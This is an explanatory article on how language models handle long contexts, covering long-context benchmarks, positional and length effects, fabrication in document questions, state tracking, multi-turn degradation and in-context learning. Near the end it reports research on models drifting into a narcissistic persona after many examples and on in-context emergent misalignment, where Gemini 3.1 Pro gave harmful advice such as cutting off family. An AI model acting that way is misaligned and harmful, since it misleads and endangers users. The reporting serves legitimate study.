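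MRCR scores have also gone down, from 78.3% near a million tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for its replacement, Opus 4.7. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that the company was phasing MRCR out. He objected that it tricks models by stacking up distractors, which is unlike the way people use long contexts, and said he preferred another test, GraphWalks. Cherny had an obvious reason to play down a poor result, but GraphWalks results allow a partial check of his argument.

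### Chains, graphs and counts

Some questions require the model to find one item before it knows what to look for next. In one RULER task, the text gives variable X1 the value 12345 and, much later, sets X2 equal to X1 and X3 equal to X2. The model must list every variable with the value 12345. Another task is to find the most frequent words in a text. Across all 13 tasks, GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000. Its effective length by RULER's measure was 64,000 tokens.

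GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, fills the context with a list of connections between nodes named with meaningless strings of characters. In the "parents" task, the model must list every node with a connection leading to a given node. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it must list the nodes a certain number of steps from a starting node. If each node leads to three others, a two-step search takes one lookup for the starting node and three more that depend on its result. The score, F1, combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed.

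| Model | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 9.4% | 82.8% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 41.2% | – | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 40.3% | 93.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 68.1% | – | 83.3% |

OpenAI published these figures, except those for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at a million tokens, which come from jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. The blogger thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% on BFS over the range from 256,000 to a million tokens. This is exactly the average of 76.9% and 40.3%, which supports the wiki's figure. It also shows why it matters which lengths a score covers.

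The BFS score hardly changed from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, while the parents score fell by 15 points. Cherny is therefore partly right, because the 46-point drop on MRCR exaggerates how much worse Opus 4.7 became. But Opus 4.7 also did worse on the parents task, which has no near-identical poems, so MRCR's distractors don't fully explain the decline.

OOLONG, a benchmark from late 2025 by Amanda Bertsch and her co-authors, asks questions whose answers depend on almost every line of the text. One part gives models long lists of items such as text messages, each with a date and a user, and asks, for example, which category of message is most common. The messages are not labelled by category, so the model has to classify each one and then count. Another part uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

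Small error rates matter far more here than in a needle test. A model that classifies each line correctly 99% of the time would find a single planted line 99% of the time, but it would make about 20 mistakes in a list of 2,000 lines, and its chance of making none is about two in a billion. Some mistakes cancel out in a count, and OOLONG gives partial credit for numbers that are nearly right, but an exact total is still unlikely. To count reliably, a model needs to work through the lines systematically, for example by writing out a running count.

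### Whether the middle still gets lost

A model's accuracy can depend on where a fact appears in the input as well as on the input's length. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 short documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when that document came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last. Without any documents, the model answered 56.1% correctly from what it had learned in training, so it did better with no documents than with the answer in the tenth. The input was only about 4,000 tokens long.

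Some models released in 2025 still have this weakness. For *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) took text from novels by Honoré de Balzac, in ten lengths up to each model's limit, and inserted a paragraph of invented facts at ten depths. They asked 30 questions about each text, some about stated facts and others about what could be inferred from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at up to a million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2, at up to 128,000, found nearly all the stated facts at every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed the U-shaped curve, getting only about half of the inferences right when the facts were in the middle.

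In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili split ten facts across a text of the maximum length. They report a separate failure, which they call distributional collapse, in which a model fails because the evidence is dispersed. Their clearest example looks more like a positional weakness, because GPT-5 mini got all ten facts when most were near the two ends of the text and none when they were clustered in the middle. They report a very small p-value for this contrast, but they calculated it as if the ten answers about one text were independent. The results for Haiku 4.5 are better evidence for their view, because the model got no more than 20% of the inferences right even when the facts were near the ends.

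All four are small or inexpensive models. For the leading models of late 2026, MRCR scores limit how much accuracy could dip in the middle of the text. Even if GPT-6 Astra lost all its points in the middle third, it would still score 89% there, assuming the requested items are spread evenly through the text. Harder questions could produce a larger dip, but developers rarely publish results by position.

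### Length by itself

Tests with long inputs usually add material that could mislead the model, so a drop in scores may be due to the content of the extra text or simply to its length. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, tried to separate the two by changing the length while keeping the task the same. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and all became less reliable as the input grew, even at copying out a string of repeated words with one different word in it. When the models had to find a fact planted in the text, scores fell faster if the question was less similar to the fact, and even one misleading sentence lowered them. The models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent text.

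Chroma sells a database for retrieving relevant passages, so it benefits if customers believe that long prompts work badly, but its findings agree with academic work. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues gave five models lengthened problems in mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could recite all the relevant information.

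They then replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which is unlikely to distract the models, and performance still fell. It fell even when they masked the irrelevant tokens so that the models attended only to the relevant ones. The most plausible remaining cause is that the problem, the question and the model's answer had all moved to positions that the models had seen less often in training.

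The evidence for a universal breaking point is much weaker. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score on reading questions fell from about 0.56 to 0.30 at about half of the model's context window. They left every text at its natural length to avoid side effects from cutting or padding, so the long and short inputs were different texts with different questions. Most of the shortest inputs came from another data set. Harder questions about longer books could account for some of the fall.

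### Invented answers in document work

Roig, who works for the enterprise software company Kamiwaza AI, used a design that avoids this problem. Software filled a database with invented facts and used fixed templates to turn them into documents, so every answer could be checked automatically. Some questions were about a single document, some required comparisons or totals across several, and some asked about people or other entities that appeared in none of them. Any specific answer to a question of the last kind was a fabrication.

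Of 26 open-weight models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 did worse at the longer length. The exception was a one-billion-parameter model that got about three-quarters of the answers wrong at both lengths. The median drop in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 3.2 points for GLM-4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 4 Scout, which has a claimed window of ten million tokens, scored 68% at 32,000 tokens, 50% at 128,000 and 46% at 200,000.

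Fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven. The lowest rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens and 3.19% at 128,000, both for GLM-4.5. None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had a rate below 10%. The worst case was GLM-4.6, which invented answers to 7% of these questions at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and about 70% at 200,000, close to the limit of its window.

Fabrication drives much of the lost accuracy for GLM-4.6 but not for the typical model, though Roig concludes that it does so in general. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median rise in fabrication was 2.7 points. The way the scores combine suggests that questions about missing entities made up about a third of the total, so this rise would account for about one of the ten points of accuracy lost. Accuracy fell more on questions that combine several documents. Alibaba's largest coding model in the study still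 answered 82% of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, but its accuracy on questions across documents fell from 93% to 61%.

Telling a model not to invent anything can reduce fabrication, but it can also make the model miss facts that are in the text. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili added such an instruction for GPT-5 mini, the share of answers free of fabrication rose from 74% to 90%. But at 272,000 tokens, the share of facts stated in the text that it reported correctly fell from 89% to 72%, because it more often answered "I don't know" when the text contained the information. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing each token) to zero did not solve the problem either. In Roig's long-context tests, it made endless repetition more common, in one case by a factor of 48.

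Qwen3-Next lost 11 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, the smallest drop among the models tested. Roig suggests that the reason may be its mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token, but several models that lost 20 points or more, including GLM-4.6, also have that design. Unlike them, Qwen3-Next uses linear attention in three-quarters of its layers. One model is not enough to establish which feature helped, but its result does not suggest that such hybrids are worse at this kind of task.

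### How attention thins out

A common explanation for these losses is dilution. Softmax weights always add up to one, so every additional token takes a share. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. Among n tokens, the relevant one gets

weight = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

where e¹⁰ is about 22,026. Among 1,000 tokens the weight is 22,026 / 23,025, or 96%. Among a million it is 22,026 / 1,022,025, or about 2%. To keep 96%, the token's lead over the others would have to grow from 10 to 16.9. In general, each tenfold increase in length requires a lead about 2.3 larger.

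Developers can design the model to account for this. The next table shows three methods applied to the same token in a million-token text.

| Method | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Multiplying all scores by 1.46, as YaRN does for an eightfold stretch | 69% |
| Attending only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens | 91% |
| Multiplying scores in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so that the lead doubles from 10 to 20 | 99.8% |

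Long-context training can also teach the model to produce larger leads. Once a model has found a passage, it can copy it into its own reasoning, closer to the answer and with fewer tokens around it. Du and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to recite the evidence before solving a problem improved its results on RULER by up to four points. A model can also divide the work. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5 search and split a long text with code and pass the parts to further model calls, which raised its score on one set of OOLONG questions from 44% to 56.5%.

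Even without these remedies, a model can still use a token that receives only 2% of the attention weight. Attention multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the value vectors of the other 999,999 tokens point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about 0.1% of the length of a single value vector. The relevant token's contribution is about twenty times as large, and later layers can amplify it. In real text the other vectors are not independent, so they cancel less completely, and this calculation can't be used to predict the input length at which a model will start to fail.

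A few high-scoring competitors can hurt performance more than a million low-scoring ones. If eight tokens in a text of only 1,000 each score 10, each gets 12% of the attention, and the model has to distinguish them in some other way, as in MRCR. Longer texts usually contain more such competitors, including outdated versions of the same fact. Dilution also cannot explain the masking experiment by Du and colleagues, in which performance fell even though the irrelevant tokens had no weight.

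## How much changing information a model can keep track of

Storing a text is easier than keeping track of what is currently true in it. A patient's log might give blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. An ordinary program would keep one number and overwrite it twice, but a model's key-value cache keeps all three. Since all three match a question about the current reading, the model has to identify the latest one and give it a higher attention score than the others. The same problem arises when a client changes a delivery date, or when a character in a story leaves the room before someone moves the keys and so doesn't know where they are.

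### Many updates to the same variable

Psychologists call it proactive interference when old memories get in the way of newer ones, as when someone types last year's PIN. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard test of this for language models. They gave each of 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, a series of values. The value of "tools" might be plunger, then ruler, then hammer. The model read a list that mixed updates to different categories, then had to give the latest value for each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

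Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one were at zero by 400 updates. The largest models still did fairly well at that point. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last update. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually many were words that had never appeared in the list.

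More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun fixed the number of updates at either 125 or 350 per category and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right with two categories and less than 5% right with all 46. Text length cannot explain that drop, and neither can outdated values alone, because each of the two categories already had at least 124 of them. The model failed when it had to report many changing values at once, although in principle it could have looked up each one separately as it wrote its answer.

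Wang and Sun conclude that models have a single limited capacity for resisting interference, comparable to human working memory. Part of their evidence is that every model's accuracy fell below 40% when each value was ten words long instead of one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get only 35% of ten-word values right even without interference.

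Among 30 open models, larger ones better resisted interference from earlier updates, while the size of the context window made no significant difference. Together, the two factors explained only 26% of the variation. Telling a model to forget the earlier updates raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and its wrong answers then clustered around values given just before the instruction. It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant gave invented ones. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45, probably because the exchange made the earlier updates look like part of a finished task.

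These tests ended in May 2025. The leading models have since become much better at telling near-identical items apart, as their MRCR scores show, so they can probably keep track of more updates than the models tested.

### Moving objects and matching letters

An update can also change a situation without stating the result. If a text says that an apple is in box A, and then that Ann moved everything from box A to box B, the reader has to infer that the apple is now in box B. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside models during such tasks. The models gathered the relevant statements all at once at the last token, when the question was clear, rather than updating a record of the boxes as they read.

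To handle removals, the models marked the object with a tag that suppressed it everywhere. This could plausibly cause an error if, say, someone took an apple out of one box while another box still held one. Tang and colleagues predicted several types of failure from this mechanism, then confirmed them in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag fixed some of these failures.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested people and models on natural stories, and both became less accurate as the situations grew more complicated. Sufficiently large models did better than the people. Entity tracking appeared in models with fewer than a billion weights, whereas earlier research with more artificial tasks had found it only in large models trained on code.

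The n-back test is a more traditional measure of working memory. A person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the series K, T, R, T, the last letter is a match for n = 2. Gong and colleagues gave the test to GPT-3.5 in 2024 and concluded from its poor scores that its working memory was limited. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) suggests instead that poor scores came from doing the wrong task. Weak models made the errors one would expect if they were comparing letters at the wrong distance throughout. GPT-3.5 began correctly but switched to a different task as its mistakes accumulated, while strong models kept to the right task.

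*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the letters stay in the context, so the model can look back at them, which a person taking the test cannot do. A low score therefore cannot mean that the model no longer has the letter. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 14 billion weights, and added lures to the series, such as a matching letter three places back when n is 2. Its title attributes the models' shared limit to reading information out. That would fit Wang and Sun's results, where the correct value was always in the text.

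### How much information has to cross the text

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of which questions about a long input are hard. Suppose the input is split into an earlier and a later part. The attention mask prevents the model from using the later part while it processes the earlier one, so it has to summarize the earlier part without knowing what follows. To answer a question about the whole input, the model can then combine the later part with this summary, which is at most *a* bits long, and with up to *b* individual tokens that it looks up in the earlier part. A task counts as easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and as hard if *a* or *b* has to grow with the input.

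| Task | What has to cross the cut | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Find the item at a given position | One token | Easy |
| Check whether two strings are identical | One bit and one token | Easy |
| Decide whether most reviews are positive | A count, which takes more bits as the list grows | Hard |
| Decide whether a chain of links connects two points | An amount that grows with the number of links | Hard |

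Comparing two strings is easy because a single mismatch shows that they differ. Counting is harder because no single item determines the answer. The first 500 of 1,000 reviews could contain anywhere from 0 to 500 positive ones, and depending on the remaining reviews, the answer could depend on the exact count. A summary of the first 500 therefore needs nine bits to distinguish the 501 possible counts. Following a chain is harder still, because any earlier link might matter later.

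Nine bits is very little compared with the thousands of numbers in each of a model's internal vectors, so the theory explains real failures only if models can reliably pass on far less information than their design allows. Schnabel and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say they don't know what causes the limit.

Their experiments fit it well. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families mostly did well on the easy tasks at every length, but none did better than guessing on the hard ones at a length of 200. The pattern was similar on realistic versions of the tasks. The models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive, and they also had trouble following a variable through a chain of assignments in code.

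Finding the latest value of a single variable should be easy by this measure, as long as attention can score later updates higher. So interference is probably a separate difficulty.

### Written reasoning as scratch space

A model can get around the limit by writing intermediate results into its context. To count positive reviews, for example, it can write a running total after each review. Once it has written "review 57: positive, total 31", the next step needs only that total and review 58. Schnabel and colleagues proved that any computation can be divided into steps that each need only a two-bit summary and three looked-up tokens, though the number of steps may be impractically large.

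The proof shows that suitable steps exist, but a model still has to produce them. When Schnabel and colleagues asked ordinary models to reason in about 250 words, performance on the hard tasks improved only modestly. The reasoning models o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did extremely well without that limit, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens.

Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that reasoning helped in only one of four pairs of models. The difference is probably due to how much writing a full record takes. A record of 46 categories with 100 updates each would have 4,600 entries, or 46,000 tokens at ten tokens an entry. The reasoning models ran out of output space at about 100 updates or earlier. Each entry would also add a value that soon became outdated. An agent that can run code avoids both problems, because a short program can store 46 values and overwrite them.

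### The same task in one message and in several

Users often leave out part of what they want and add it later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect by giving models the same tasks whole and in pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, then adds one fact per message. If the melting comes last, a model may already have answered three hours (60 divided by 20) and have to abandon that answer.

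Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the task was given in pieces over several messages. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Splitting the task across two messages was enough to cause the loss in the two models that Laban and colleagues tested for this. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks, including scores for two attempted remedies.

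| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, repeating all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message listing them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier conversation must have caused the drop. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their own previous answers. Long replies made this worse by adding more assumptions.

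The models could often still do the task when it was given in pieces. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of around 30 points.

Later studies found similar losses. According to *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 60% of the performance they had when they received all the pieces in one message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss persisted when the system also retrieved documents. It also found that Llama 3.3 70B's five-point lead over a Gemma model disappeared when questions came in pieces.

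*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss from splitting a task into pieces varied widely by model and task, and a better score on whole tasks did not predict a smaller loss. In about a third of nearly 3,000 task-model pairs, the model did clearly worse when given the task in pieces.

To find out how much the models' own replies contributed, Li and colleagues replayed the conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100, but that average combines conversations that the old replies hurt with others that they helped. Li and colleagues also selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and tried several single-reply replacements in each. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome. Some would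 probably have improved by chance, because they were selected for poor results and each was tried several times.

Models' answers also get worse after the first question in real conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from actual patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The cause is harder to isolate here because follow-up questions may be more difficult.

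### What is in the window and what is active

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a smaller working store inside the model. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's internal vectors that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. A vector with a strong component in the "spider" direction therefore represents a spider in a form that the model could report.

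The model also reasons with these representations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the representation of "spider" was active, though the word wasn't in the prompt or the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacements like this worked on 70% of 50 similar questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this set of representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately.

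About 25 such directions were typically active at one position, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal vectors. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were active at any point. That number stayed the same as the list grew to 80 words, because older words dropped out as new ones arrived. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole category became active, including words the model had not yet read, so the model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each word.

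This supports a distinction between what is in the window and what is active. All 80 words were in the context, where attention could find them again, so six is not a limit on how many words the model can use over a whole answer. Six also shouldn't be equated with the four to seven items of human working memory, because the count depends on the cutoff for calling a word active, and only one or two words were active within a single layer.

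Models also use information that is not in this active set. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a certain width, it put the line breaks in about the right place, although no numbers were in the active set. When asked how many characters a line had, numbers became active and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

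Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The method misses many concepts that take more than one token to write. The lists were also far too short to test whether the small active set causes failures on long inputs.

One result does connect it with written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest of these directions at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to write. This hurt performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its context instead of holding them internally.

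## What models learn from examples in the context

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its context, with no change to its weights. If a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth without a label, the model will usually supply the label. It learned in training to recognise favourable reviews, so the three examples only indicate which task the user means. If the user swaps the labels, so that favourable reviews are marked "negative", the examples conflict with what the model learned in training, and three are rarely enough to make it follow the new labels.

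The size of the window limits how many examples a user can give. At 30 tokens each, about 136 examples fit into 4,096 tokens and about 33,000 into a million. Examples that include written reasoning are much longer. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes geometry examples about 30 times as long as those in a standard test of sorting bank customers' questions, so typically no more than a few hundred fit.

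### From a few examples to thousands

"Many-Shot In-Context Learning" (2024), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was the first systematic study of prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples. Performance improved on a wide range of tasks, and with enough examples the model even followed swapped sentiment labels. In "Beyond Many-Shot Translation" (2026), Salim, Carlin and colleagues note that the results on some tasks, including translation, were comparable to those of fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the examples and changes its weights. They also note that the largest number of examples did not always give the best result.

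More examples can help because the model learns a rule from the whole set, or because the set is more likely to contain a close match for the new question. *AdapShot* (2026) cites a study by Zou and colleagues that separated these effects. Models handled 64,000 tokens of examples when they needed only the similar ones, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens when they had to learn from all of them. *AdapShot* also cites work by Amanda Bertsch and colleagues in which extra examples helped most on tasks with many possible labels. Close matches could explain much of that gain, since a few examples can't cover 77 labels.

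To test how far the gains continue, Salim and colleagues gave two models with million-token windows between 128 and about a million tokens of material for translating to and from Javanese and Sundanese. Translation quality improved at first, levelled off after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and fell in the upper half of the window, in some cases below the score with no examples. The models have only seven and eight billion weights, and one also began to write abnormally long answers near the end of its window. The fall may therefore reflect general trouble with very long prompts more than a limit on learning from examples.

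Training can help a model benefit from more examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a language model that received extra training on prediction tasks generated from millions of artificial cause-and-effect models. Its accuracy on new tasks of this type kept rising as the number of examples grew from 8 to 1,024, and matched that of random forests, a standard statistical method.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

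In the best-known demonstration of learning from a long context, also from 2024, Google had Gemini 1.5 translate from English into Kalamang using reference materials placed in its context. Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with almost no presence on the web, so a model can hardly have learned it in training. The materials came from a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book and include a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and some translated sentences. Google reported that Gemini translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. According to *Cartridges* (2025), even a 100,000-token selection from the grammar is too long for Llama 3 models once the word list and sentences are added.

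Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, criticised this evaluation because the test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, and the human learner, who was not fluent, rated both the model's translations and their own. Aycock and colleagues then split the grammar book into translated example sentences and explanations, and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with each. The scores below measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

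| Material in the context | Approximate tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences only | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A small number of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the improvement comes from the example sentences. When translating into Kalamang, a small translation model fine-tuned on those sentences scored within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book.

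Glosses, which label each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical function, qualify this conclusion a little. Adding them raised the score for translation into Kalamang by seven points, so Gemini apparently could use grammar attached to a particular sentence, though it gained little from pages of explanation. About 800 tokens of examples also did better than the whole book in that direction, so a long context was hardly necessary for this well-known task. These results come from a single inexpensive model from 2024, and later models may use the explanations better.

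### The power law

The benefit of each further example usually shrinks in a regular way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build on earlier findings that prediction quality follows a power law in the number of examples. In its simplest form,

loss = C × N^(−α)

where N is the number of examples and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. C and α depend on the model and the task.

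Suppose, for illustration, that C is 2 and α is 0.5. The loss is then 2 after one example, 1 after four, 0.5 after 16, 0.125 after 256 and 0.0625 after 1,024. These losses correspond to probabilities of 14%, 37%, 61%, 88% and 94%. Every fourfold increase in examples halves the loss, but the gain in probability shrinks from 24 percentage points between 4 and 16 examples to six between 256 and 1,024.

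### How gradual evidence can cause a sudden change

Bigelow and colleagues treat in-context learning as Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are two ways of behaving, such as the model's usual character and a narcissistic one. Each example that fits the second behaviour raises its odds. The logarithms of the odds add up, which gives

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

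The starting value b is strongly negative for a behaviour that training has made unlikely. γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less, in line with the power law. The probability of the new behaviour is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which gives an S-shaped curve.

Another invented example shows the effect, with b = −6, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
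|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | −3 | 5% |
| 36 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 144 | 3 | 95% |

After 16 examples the log odds are halfway to the switch point, but the model still behaves as usual 95% of the time, so someone testing it then would see little reason for concern. If the starting value b were −3 instead of −6, the switch would come after 16 examples instead of 64.

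Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model up to 128 questions asking whether it would say a given statement, each already answered yes or no to fit one of five personalities. They also pushed the model towards or away from each personality by adding a vector to its internal states, which in their account changes only b. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's average behaviour at 0.98, and its predicted switch points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

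These fits are impressive, but the predictions were for strengths of the added vector that Bigelow and colleagues had left out when fitting the formula. That is easier than forecasting a switch from the first few examples alone, which is what a developer would want. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than single answers. It was tested on three models, each with at most nine billion weights. A good fit doesn't prove that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule, because other gradual processes can produce the same curve.

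### Representations that reorganise

A long context can also change how a model represents the words in it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by stepping repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one. The context never included the grid itself, but as the list grew, the model's internal vectors for the words took on the grid's layout.

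Park and colleagues measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average vector for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours' vectors move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy at naming a valid next word began to rise quickly. If the model had only copied pairs of neighbours from earlier in the list, its accuracy curve would have had a different shape. With larger grids, the model needed more context before its accuracy rose quickly, and this threshold also followed a power law.

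When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new circular order, the normal weekly circle learned in training remained the strongest pattern in the model's vectors, and the new one appeared in weaker components. But with enough context, the model followed the new order in its answers.

A model may form such a map without being able to use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid experiment with four open models. The models reliably continued the list when it was in their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, though their internal maps were just as good. In a harder test, the models saw pairs of words related by a rule, such as being two squares apart, and had to apply that rule to another word.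 The best results were around 40%, on the smallest grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the researchers gave them each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Leading reasoning models did better on this test but were still unreliable.

### Bad examples and unrelated questions

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behaviour caused by narrow bad examples. Researchers first observed it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They could not reproduce the effect with examples in the context. Later that year, Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the context could cause it.

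In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant recommending either reckless investments or dangerous sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The model gave misaligned answers 31% of the time after the financial examples and 32% after the sports examples. The rates were almost as high on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. For instance, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

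Other models were much less susceptible. With financial examples, the rate of misaligned answers was 11% for Grok 4.1 and under 2% for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each, so the true rates could be as high as about 10%.

More examples did not make Gemini worse. The table gives its rate of misaligned answers among those coherent enough to score.

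| Number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 41% | 40% | 40% | 27% | 9% | 8% |
| False beliefs | 3% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% | 13% |

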